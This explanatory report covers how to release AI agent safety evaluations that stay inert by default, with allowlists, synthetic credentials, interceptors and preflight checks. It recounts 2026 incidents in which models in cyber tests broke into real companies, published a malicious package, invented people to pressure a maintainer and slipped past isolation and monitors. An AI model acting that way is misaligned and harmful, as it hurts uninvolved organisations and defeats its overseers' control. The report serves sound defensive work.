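# Releasing agent safety evaluations that are inert by default: outbound allowlists, synthetic credentials and action interceptors

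## What an agent safety evaluation is and what "inert by default" means

An agent safety evaluation is a test that gives an AI model a set of software tools, a task and often a temptation or a target, and records what the model does with them. Researchers use these tests to learn whether a model will leak a secret it finds in an inbox, break into a computer or delete files to reach a goal, ideally before anyone relies on it. Many teams publish their evaluations so that others can repeat them. Publishing one gives strangers a program that can send mail, use passwords, delete data or attack machines, and one wrong setting can point it at real people. Whoever releases it has to ship it in a state where it has no effect outside the test, and let each user confirm this before a run.

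### One short run

An *agent* is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, not only by answering in text. *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework Inspect, describes a very small example. The test puts a file named bar.txt in a directory and asks the model whether the file is there. The model can't see the directory directly, so it produces a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool (here, one that lists files) and the directory to list. The request goes to the *harness*, the software that passes the model its task, executes its tool calls and records the run. The harness runs the listing command in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and returns the output to the model. The model then makes another call or answers "yes", and a scoring function checks the answer.

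Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides the harness into the part that runs and grades tests and the part that turns a model into an agent. This division rarely matters for containment, so this report uses "harness" for both. The guide's distinction between a run's transcript and its outcome, the state of the environment at the end, is more useful. A booking agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Graders check the database, which can be fictional from the start, so a test can score a harmful action without that action ever reaching an airline.

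As in the file-listing example, Inspect runs a tool's own code in the main evaluation process, outside the sandbox. Only the commands that the code explicitly hands over run inside. If an author wrote an email tool in the obvious way, with a few lines that connect to a mail server, it would send real mail from the user's machine even if the sandbox were completely sealed.

### Why these tests are riskier than ordinary benchmarks

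A safety evaluation often measures behaviour that is itself hazardous, unlike a coding benchmark that asks an agent to fix a bug. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the agent succeeds by breaking into another machine to retrieve a hidden secret. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues), which sets out AISI's rules for evaluations that outsiders submit, forbids encouraging an agent to do anything unsafe, illegal or unethical in the real world, and suggests simulation instead. The test must still invite the hazardous act, but in a setting where it does no harm.

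Testers also tend to remove protections. Companies usually release models with classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests, and testers switch them off to find out what the underlying model can do. Anthropic describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Models with downloadable weights have no provider-side filter when users run them on their own hardware. In both cases, the test environment has to prevent harm without help from these filters.

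Evaluators also run each task many times, because model outputs vary from run to run. If each run independently has probability *p* of producing a harmful act, the chance of at least one such act in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in ten thousand, that chance is about 1% over a hundred runs and about 63% over ten thousand.

Nobody knows *p* in advance. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) found six runs among 141,006 in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems, or roughly one in 23,500. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 10 runs out of 122 in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The two rates measure different things, since Anthropic's review pooled many evaluations and AISI's figure comes from a single hard challenge with internet access deliberately enabled. But the gap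 between them suggests that relying on a short pilot is risky. Even fifty clean runs are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of nearly 6%.

### What publication adds

When an institute runs an agent safety evaluation, someone there is responsible for the run. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes senior owners and technical leads deciding on isolation case by case. When AISI's agents misbehaved in July 2026, its security team noticed odd traffic and stopped the runs within about an hour. A *release* is the published package of code, environments, prompts, data and instructions. It may go to a student with a laptop, who has no senior owner or security team.

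Whoever publishes an evaluation knows almost nothing about the laptop it may run on. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. On a working developer's machine, those permissions may cover cloud keys in the home directory, a logged-in mail account and a company network whose internal services trust any machine already on it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt that looked like routine setup work but also told the model to read the cloud credentials file and send its contents to an outside address. The model complied in 24 of 25 attempts. An evaluation that tempts an agent to look for secrets should not run where the agent can reach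 a real credentials file.

Users also vary in skill, and asking them to approve each risky step does not make up for a lack of it. Anthropic's users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. The company concluded that users of its product for non-programmers should not have to judge shell commands at all, and it put the agent's code behind a fixed boundary.

The author also does not know which model people will test. A release stays online for years, and users will run it with models that did not exist when the author judged it safe. AISI accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. An old release may no longer have anyone responsible for reassessing its risks.

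### From fail-safe defaults to "inert by default"

An evaluation is *inert by default* if, as shipped, it cannot affect anything outside the test, and if enabling any live effect takes a separate, deliberate step. The phrase is descriptive and does not name an existing standard.

"Inert by default" is based on the principle of "fail-safe defaults", one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). The paper credits the principle to E. Glaser in 1965 and states it as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion" (reproduced in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*, university lecture slides). A system that follows this principle denies access unless someone has explicitly granted it.

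Saltzer and Schroeder's best argument for blocking by default is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose an author wants to stop a test from sending mail and writes a list of forbidden mail servers. If the list omits one, mail to that server goes through, nothing looks broken, and the error can survive for months. If the author instead blocks everything except the two destinations the test needs, and forgets to list one of them, the test fails on the first afternoon and somebody fixes it. In a related point about simplicity, Saltzer and Schroeder note that normal use does not exercise improper access paths and so will not reveal them. That is a good reason to test protections on purpose, because a successful run is no evidence that they work.

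After several incidents with AI agents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. DIGIT summarises the advice as saying that organisations should deny agents network access by default where possible and permit only the connections they need.

Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that denying access may no longer be enough as a safe default once computers run cars and planes. The objection is sound for planes, but it mostly doesn't apply to evaluations, where a refusal just wastes a run. It would matter for a test in which the agent controls physical equipment, since cutting the connection halfway through a movement may be worse than letting the movement finish.

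Otherwise careful designs tend to fail on the second half of the definition, which requires a separate and deliberate act to open access. Inspect, for example, creates its standard sandboxes with Docker. If the user supplies no Docker configuration file, Inspect generates one that switches the network off. A custom file replaces the generated one entirely, and Docker's default network has outbound internet access. A user who writes a file only to raise a memory limit, and leaves out the network line, therefore connects the agent to the internet without deciding to.

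METR's *Isolation Levels*, documentation from an independent AI evaluation organisation, describes a more robust design. At its strict level, whoever launches the evaluations must name the hosts that the sandbox may reach, and the downloaded task cannot grant itself access. If the task requests internet access and the launcher has allowed none, the system does not start the run. A system *fails closed* when it blocks an action or a run because a protection is missing, broken or inconclusive. METR's standard level is looser, because a single line in the task's own files opens access to the whole internet. This is unsuitable for a release to strangers, because the task's writer decides whether to allow access, and the person whose machine is at risk may never read that line.

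### Route, authority and effect

An agent's action can harm people outside the test only if three conditions are met. Suppose an agent acting as an office assistant finds a customer list and decides to send it to a competitor.

| What the action needs | In the example | Control that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| A route out | A connection from the test environment to a mail server | An *egress allowlist*, a list of the only outside destinations the environment may contact |
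| Authority | A password that the mail server accepts | A *synthetic credential*, a made-up password, key or token that looks usable but that no real system accepts |
| An operation that takes effect | Delivery of the message to a real person | A *mock recipient*, a stand-in that receives the message and passes nothing on, or an *interceptor*, a component that can let an action through, simulate it, refuse it or end the run |

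If any one of these is missing, the customer list stays where it is, so in principle one control would be enough. But each control can fail, and the controls are less independent than they appear in the table.

Withholding authority is the weakest control to rely on alone, because an agent with a route out can often gain authority along the way. The models in Anthropic's July 2026 report got into real systems through weak passwords and services that required no password. An agent with a real key but no route out can do little, at least until someone opens the network. An author who has time to get only one control right should limit the route.

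People underestimate the effects an agent's requests can have. Even a request that only fetches a web page can carry a stolen secret in its URL. An allowlist does not rule out harmful effects, because the agent can still do whatever the listed destinations permit. Anthropic now considers each entry a grant of capability as well as a permitted address. METR similarly cautions that isolation in its own sandboxes limits where an agent can go, but not what it does there.

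Stacking controls multiplies safety only if no single setting can turn them all off. Inspect has such a setting in its "local" sandbox type, which provides no sandboxing and runs commands as the current user on the user's own machine. Changing "docker" to "local" in one line, perhaps because Docker would not install, gives the agent that user's network access, saved logins and real files to delete.

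AISI divides isolation slightly differently, into tooling (which tools the model has and whether it can run code), host (whether it can escape to the underlying machine) and network. Network corresponds to route, and tooling roughly corresponds to effect. Authority has no category of its own, although host isolation protects the machine and so, indirectly, any credentials stored on it. A public release has to treat authority separately because its developers can't know which credentials are on users' machines, as an institute can with its own servers.

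The table does not include instructions to the model. Anthropic distinguishes limits on what an agent can do, which come from its environment, from influences on what it tends to do, which come from training, prompts and filters. A prompt telling the agent to stay off the internet is an influence. It may well help, but it does not remove the route, the authority or the effect.

### Three causes of failure

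Three disclosures from the summer of 2026 show that a test can reach the outside world for quite different reasons, which need different remedies.

The simplest cause is a wrong setting. In Anthropic's case, the models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the environment allowed it. Nobody had intended this or checked for it. The remedy is a *preflight check*, a test of the protections in the actual run environment that must pass before the agent may start. Trying to reach an outside address would have revealed the open connection in seconds.

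AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the agents used it to act against real people and projects. A preflight check of the network would not have helped, because the access was intended. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. They used access that the testers had granted to exceed their *scope*, which is the set of targets, actions and networks that an agent is authorised to use in a test. The remedy in this case is to restrict access to a few named destinations, use mock recipients, and place an interceptor in front of any destructive action. AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

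The remaining cause is a flaw in the isolation itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and got around the controls meant to keep them offline. Whoever releases an evaluation can do least about this cause, since the flaw may be in software that someone else wrote and that had passed every check. Stronger isolation helps, and AISI recommends full virtual machines for high-risk tests. It also helps to leave nothing of value within the agent's reach. If the sandbox holds only synthetic credentials, an agent that breaks out of it takes no real keys.

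An incident can involve both an operational failure and a fault in the model. Anthropic first described its cases as closer to an operational failure. After a longer investigation, which also found a fourth incident, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. The company still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as planned. If so, the incidents were possible only because of the wrong setting, and the agents' conduct determined how serious they became. That is a reason to correct the setting first and then address the conduct as well.

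## Test runs that reached real people and systems in 2026

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models before their release, built the environment that unintentionally gave Anthropic's models an internet connection. Three of its other customers, OpenAI, Meta and Google, have since reported that their models broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. UK AISI's incident was separate and began with a connection its staff had opened on purpose. The published accounts are fairly clear about which controls were missing, but less reliable on what the models believed and how many organisations they harmed.

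### Four incidents on a network that should have been offline

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, three in July and a fourth in September. All happened in capture-the-flag exercises where the model was wrongly told in its prompt that it had no internet access. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In its July review, Anthropic judged that the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious impact. Irregular had invented a company for the model to attack, but the name happened to match a real company's website. In four separate runs, the model got stuck on the fictional target, found the real company online and broke into it. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in the most aggressive run, the model downloaded every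 user's email address, collected chat histories and deleted records. The model had identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It stopped when the company's system no longer responded.

Claude Mythos 5 affected organisations it had not targeted. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them, so the harm was smaller than if they had been ordinary users' systems. But one vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database.

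The other two incidents began when an exercise broke. An unreleased research model lost its target because the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model looked for other targets, scanned about 9,000 addresses and compromised a real company's application. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped on its own, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

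In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It determined that the task had become impossible and tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the stop command from working. It tried to stop seven more times. Between attempts, it kept looking for a way to finish the task, gained administrator access to a stranger's machine and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model had used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process. A release author can remove this hazard with little effort by testing the stop command.

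In July, Anthropic listed measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: testing every path to the internet before the evaluations began, watching the logs during the runs, and reading the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. Only the testing would have worked before any harm was possible.

### The search through old transcripts

The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had not noticed them either and started looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had found the six runs, out of 141,006, that made up the first three incidents. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on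 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

That count was too low. The July review had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and the January incident was among them. This brought the total to seven runs.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

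This is good evidence that such incidents were rare at Anthropic, but it isn't proof. A model did the second stage of the review, and one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. The January incident also went unnoticed for about seven months, even though the company had kept the transcripts and could search them. Someone who downloads a released evaluation may keep no transcripts at all.

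The longer investigation also led Anthropic to withdraw its first account of what the models believed. In July it had written that they attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the simulation. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the run one at a time, the copies judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. Opus 4.7 was never confused about this, since it described its target as real. When writing up a test incident, it is much safer to rely on the record of what the agent did than on the agent's explanation.

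METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this investigation is separate from METR's 5 November report on AI-assisted research at Anthropic. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

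### Internet access by design at UK AISI

UK AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July, while the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. It ran seven models on them, for 122 runs in all. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

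The rate of out-of-bounds runs differed greatly between models. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five, went out of bounds.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also sent messages and files to real people. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, which it credits largely to the caution of people outside the institute. One member of the public was suspicious of a file and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

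The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 found accounts in the real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI runs had created. Runs that share the internet are therefore not independent. Because one agent's misconduct can make the next agent's easier, a risk estimate that multiplies a per-run probability by the number of runs can be too low.

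The odd traffic that alerted AISI's security team was data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. General security monitoring detected it, as AISI had nothing built to watch the evaluation itself. If the agent had used only ordinary web traffic, the activity might well have lasted longer.

AISI has run other faulty tests. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* mentions a model that was accidentally given an impossible challenge, tried to get into the evaluation infrastructure and set off a security alert. In December, AISI published results from a new and much harder cyber range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router had given the models a shortcut to protected parts of that network. The machines it led to were simulated, so the mistake distorted a measurement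 but harmed nobody. Even careful institutions will keep making configuration errors, so it matters a great deal which systems those errors let a model reach.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Of these cases, only the attack on Hugging Face was a clear failure of isolation. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which had been working on a hacking challenge before deployment.

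OpenAI's incident with Irregular was much simpler. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI's models had also received a prompt that ruled out internet access, and the fictional target's name again matched a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for it. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 4 August and wrote that Irregular had identified no impact beyond the site's data.

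Meta followed a day later with a short statement that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service after a misconfiguration by Irregular. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, pass on a report in The Information that the model had altered the other company's internal environment. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

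On 18 September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that the model guessed a password to break into one company, which had the same name as the fictional target. In the other two cases, the model searched the web for that name and found other companies' credentials in public repositories. Google says the model stopped in all three cases.

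### Irregular's account beside its customers'

In its own August account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario and argues that they are not materially separate incidents. In that scenario, the model helps a malicious employee access a production database. Irregular says the issue occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's July figures are consistent with this.

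The claim about a single scenario is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic has published. Anthropic wrote in July that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and it later placed the fourth in another challenge. The shared company name explains the Opus 4.7 incident, but not the package on PyPI or the research model that looked for a new target after its original target had shut down. "One underlying issue" fairly describes the open connection that all the incidents had in common, but agents used that connection in several scenarios.

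Irregular and Anthropic also describe the prompts differently. Irregular says the instructions gave the model the target's name and internal addresses, and that models targeted the real domain without being told to. Anthropic reports that none of its four prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could search. Both accounts can be accurate, because giving a model an address doesn't restrict it to that address. But Irregular's account makes the models look disobedient, while Anthropic's suggests that the instructions were incomplete.

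AISI's experience gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's view in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Agents left the permitted networks even though AISI's prompt, according to OpenAI, listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. The prompt did not, however, explain how agents could and could not use the open internet.

The companies gave somewhat different explanations for the open connection. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, while OpenAI and Meta described a misconfiguration. Irregular called the access unintentional, but in the same post defended controlled internet access as sometimes critical to a realistic test. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed this the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular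 CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026). A preflight check would have detected the open connection regardless of who was responsible for closing it.

### Criticism of the disclosures

Security specialists criticized Irregular's post. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that a shared root cause does not make several break-ins a single incident. He also notes that Irregular gave no dates, no criteria for checking its improvements and no names of the people responsible for them, leaving outsiders nothing to test. Irregular did not say how many incidents there were. The Record contrasts this with AISI, which named the models, counted the actions and said when it detected them.

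Woodward is right about the counting, because the affected companies need to know how many systems the agents entered, even though the number of causes matters to whoever has to repair the environment. Outsiders cannot work out the number of systems from the disclosures, because several developers' models may have attacked the same company. The Record also complained that Irregular did not say whether it had notified the affected third parties, but the current post says they were told.

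Irregular's timing is harder to defend. In early August, the company would not tell a reporter whether other clients were affected (The Record, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It wrote in the summary of its own post that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google had not yet done so. When Google commented in September, Irregular confirmed that it had informed the affected developers in late July.

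Google notified the three companies of the break-ins but did not disclose them publicly. It told the Wall Street Journal that the break-ins had not harmed the companies and so did not warrant public disclosure, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. But others running the same kind of test could have learned from the mistake, whether or not it had caused harm.

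Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the piecemeal announcements also misled the public about the cause. In Constantin's view, they suggested that four developers had lost control of four models because the models had become so capable, when the cause was one misconfigured environment, a problem of managing a supplier. This argument is persuasive about the open connection, but it leaves out the models' conduct once they were through it, which varied a good deal.

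### How far this evidence reaches

All of these were cybersecurity evaluations, mostly run by professionals, in which agents were told to attack something and the usual filters were switched off. They are only indirect evidence about the risks of publicly released evaluations. An agent that sorts a fictional inbox has less reason to break into a company, and a single user will do far fewer runs than Anthropic did. But that user has nobody to investigate a bad run or notify its victims.

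Irregular's position is the closest to that of someone releasing an evaluation, because it built an environment that several organisations relied on, and its mistake affected all of them. These customers were among the world's best-resourced AI developers, yet nobody recognised the open connection until one of them searched its old transcripts. People who download a free evaluation are unlikely to inspect it more closely than these developers did.

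The table leaves out Hugging Face, where the isolation itself failed. Wherever it lists a network block, a preflight check was missing too.

| Incident | Cause | Missing control | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with the fictional target's name (four runs) | Unintended internet access; a name already in use | Network block; a check of the name before each run | The company's system stopped responding, in the run that Anthropic studied most closely |
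| Mythos 5 publishes a package that 15 real systems run | Unintended internet access | Network block | PyPI removed the package; the session later timed out |
| Research model compromises a company's application | Unintended internet access; the target shut down mid-run | Network block; an automatic end to the run when the target disappears | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early Opus 4.6 enters a third party's machine | Unintended internet access; an unreachable target | Network block; a working stop command | The token budget ran out |
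| Agents in UK AISI's test act against real people and projects (10 runs) | Deliberate, open internet access | A short list of permitted destinations; live monitoring of the evaluation | A general security alert, after which staff ended the runs; a maintainer had refused the malicious code |
| OpenAI model exploits a real website in Irregular's test | Unintended internet access; a name already in use | Network block; a check of the name before each run | Not given in OpenAI's August statement |
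| Meta model exploits a third party's service in Irregular's test | Unintended internet access | Network block | Not given in Meta's August statement |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems in Irregular's test | Unintended internet access; a name already in use | Network block; a check of the name before each run | The model stopped, according to Google |

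## Blocking outbound traffic and writing an allowlist

An author who wants to avoid Irregular's mistake should check whether the underlying software blocks outbound traffic, because it may not do so by default. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, states in its *Internet access* documentation that every sandbox can reach the internet unless the customer turns this off. Vercel, which sells a similar service, has the same default. This suits customers who are building products, since most programs need internet access. A safety evaluation should instead block all outbound traffic except to destinations on an allowlist, which can often be empty.

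### The path of one request

If an agent runs a command to fetch a page from docs.python.org, Python's documentation site, the environment can stop the request at several points.

The command starts by asking a name server for the site's numeric address. If the name server answers only for listed names, most requests to unlisted sites fail at this step. This is a weak barrier by itself, because a program that already has the address doesn't need the lookup.

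The operating system then chooses a network interface, the real or virtual network card through which the request will leave. If the sandbox has no interface, the request cannot leave the sandbox. Docker's "none" setting removes the interface from the container, Docker's lightweight form of sandbox, according to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*. This document is part of the documentation for Hawk, METR's evaluation platform.

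If there is an interface, the request should next reach a firewall outside the sandbox. A basic firewall filters only by numeric addresses and ports, the numbered channels that separate web traffic from mail and other services. Many websites can share one address, so allowing an address may allow more sites than the author intended. Some firewalls therefore also check the site name that a program normally sends when it sets up an encrypted connection. Vercel's firewall does this and rejects unlisted destinations before the program sends any data.

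A proxy is a server that forwards requests for other programs. If it decrypts the traffic, it can also check which page a program is requesting and which method it is using, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit data. The environment needs this information to let an agent read a site but not upload to it.

The destination can also refuse the request, for instance by asking for a password, but by then the request has reached somebody else's computer and the author no longer controls what happens. In UK AISI's test, malicious code reached that point before a project maintainer rejected it.

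### No network, an internal network or a filtering proxy

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing beyond its own container | Work on files, code or data already in the sandbox | Cannot include a second machine |
| Internal network | Other machines in the same test | Fictional mail servers, websites and hacking targets | A machine that also has internet access can pass traffic on |
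| Filtering proxy | The internal machines and the outside hosts on the allowlist | Tests that need a real outside service | The proxy may have flaws, and a listed service may do more than the author expects |

More tests can run without network access than one might expect, because the harness can control the sandbox without using the sandbox's network. Hawk normally sends commands and files through the management interface of Kubernetes, the software that runs its containers, and network rules don't affect that channel. METR also recommends blocking all network access for any container that holds reference solutions or hidden tests, which the agent should never be able to read.

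If a machine on an internal network also has internet access, an agent that takes over the machine gains that access too. A fictional mail server, for example, might have internet access to fetch updates. In Hawk, internet access applies to a whole sandbox, so enabling it for one container could enable it for the others. Hawk refuses to run a configuration that specifies internet access for one container and an internal network for another. METR warns, however, that Docker follows its own rules and that Hawk's cluster-wide protections don't apply when someone runs the same test locally. An author who developed an evaluation on a well-defended cluster therefore shouldn't promise the same isolation on a laptop.

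Inspect supports all three arrangements. UK AISI released its Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025 with three plugins: Docker Compose for tests with several containers, Kubernetes for larger environments, and Proxmox for full virtual machines. With Docker, the author uses the configuration file to choose between no network, an internal network and ordinary internet access. The Kubernetes plugin also accepts a list of permitted domain names and IP address ranges, and it blocks everything else.

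A virtual machine mainly protects the computer it runs on. The agents in UK AISI's July incident were in virtual machines, but the internet connection was open, so they didn't need to break out, and none of them tried.

### Rules that the agent can ignore

Programs can bypass a proxy's allowlist unless something outside the sandbox also blocks direct connections. An environment variable often directs programs to the proxy, but a program can ignore it. If an author tries to download something from an unlisted site and the proxy blocks it, that shows only that the download tool follows the variable, not that the sandbox is closed. An agent can likewise ignore a prompt that tells it to stay offline.

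*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by the blogger georgebuilds, scores seven layers of a sandbox from 0 to 4 by how hard their protections are to bypass. The network is the fourth layer. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains the steps more fully.

| Score | Meaning | Example for outbound traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Open internet access |
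| 1 | Cooperative: the program can ignore the rule | A proxy address in the program's settings |
| 2 | Enforced by software that the program cannot bypass from inside, but that an operator can reconfigure | A filtering proxy outside the sandbox, with no other way out |
| 3 | Enforced by the kernel, the core of the operating system, and irreversible once applied | A kernel rule that stops a process from opening connections |
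| 4 | Structural: the resource does not exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

The step from 1 to 2 matters most for a release, because a protection that scores 1 depends on the agent's cooperation, which is often what the evaluation is testing. The step from 2 to 3 also matters more than it would inside a company, because the "operator" who can reconfigure the protection is whoever downloaded the release.

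A single score can hide how a combined system works. One of Hawk's stricter modes runs the agent in a virtual machine with no network card. A relay carries each connection to a proxy outside the machine. Name lookups return placeholders, so the machine never receives a site's real address. The missing card would score a 4, but if the author allows one outside host, blocking all the others depends on the proxy, which scores a 2. This is a good reason to leave the allowlist empty when the test permits it.

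OpenAI's incident with Hugging Face shows how a network boundary that scores 2 can fail. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in a proxy for downloading software packages. TechRadar's article gives the boundary a 2 but also says the models routed around the proxy, which would suggest a weaker arrangement. SC Media's account fits the score better because it describes a real barrier with a flaw.

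The scale is a poor guide to whether a sandbox is inert by default. The taxonomy gives E2B a 2 for its network boundary, even though E2B's sandboxes start with internet access on, because the score describes the control a customer could use, whatever the initial setting. The scores are also provisional. The taxonomy is a first version awaiting community review, and TechRadar notes that nearly all of its product scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests.

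A correctly written rule can still have no effect, because Kubernetes accepts network policies whether or not anything enforces them. ADMIN Magazine's *Kubernetes networking in the kernel* gives the example of Flannel, a common networking plugin that does not support such policies. A user whose cluster runs Flannel could install a release with a correct allowlist and still leave the agent's outbound traffic unblocked.

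### What an allowlist entry should contain

Suppose some tasks in an evaluation really do require the agent to consult Python's documentation online. A good entry would look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Host | docs.python.org |
| Port | 443, for encrypted web traffic |
| Methods | GET and HEAD, which retrieve information |
| Path | Only pages under /3/library/ |
| Purpose | Tasks 4 to 9 ask the agent to look up library functions |
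| Owner | A named maintainer of the release |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027 |

Software can enforce the first four fields. At Hawk's strict level, an agent can normally reach a listed host only on the two standard web ports, and Hawk's proxy accepts only requests that retrieve information and carry at most one byte of content. An author who needs anything else writes a separate rule with its own methods and paths. For three large code-hosting sites, including GitHub, Hawk makes an exception that lets an agent download a project but not upload changes to it. UK AISI's agents used GitHub for most of their misconduct, and a rule of this kind would have blocked the malicious code submission.

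The purpose and owner fields are for people reading the allowlist. Without a stated purpose, nobody can tell two years later whether an entry is still needed, and leaving it in looks safer than removing it. The expiry date protects users after the maintainers have stopped updating the list, because a domain name can lapse and pass to a new owner, or a harmless service can add a feature for posting messages. Once an entry has expired, the run should fail closed with an error that names it.

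Wildcards remove most of this precision. Docker's example of "strict control" is a list that includes "*.pypi.org", which matches any name ending in ".pypi.org". That includes upload.pypi.org, where people publish new packages. An author who used this wildcard to let the agent install packages would also let it contact the service that Claude Mythos 5 used to publish malware. Wildcards also cover any names that the site's owner adds later and, on hosting platforms that give each customer a subdomain, pages written by strangers.

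Hawk does not allow wildcards at its strict level, which creates some tedious work for the author. Downloading a model from Hugging Face, for example, uses at least two more hosts with quite different names, and the download fails until the author lists them.

Such failures can be hard to spot. If an author leaves a host off the allowlist at Hawk's strict level, the connection fails inside the sandbox and Hawk itself reports no error. The agent sees the failure first and may start looking for another way to finish the task. Anthropic's fourth incident began with an unreachable target. The harness should therefore record each refused connection and show it to the user. The author should also complete every task at least once with the final allowlist in place.

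### The model's own API

Most models run on their developers' servers, so every step of a run requires a call to the model's API, the interface through which programs send the model text. Many evaluations need no other outside connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets a default for organisations that test its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards. Their cyber evaluations should have no internet access except a connection to the model's API.

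The sandbox itself usually doesn't need even that. Because Inspect runs outside the sandbox, it can act as a broker that calls the model and passes only the resulting commands inside. Hawk works the same way, and its sandboxes contain neither the API key nor the address of the service that forwards requests to the model. If the user runs a model with downloadable weights on the same computer, the broker needs no outside connection either.

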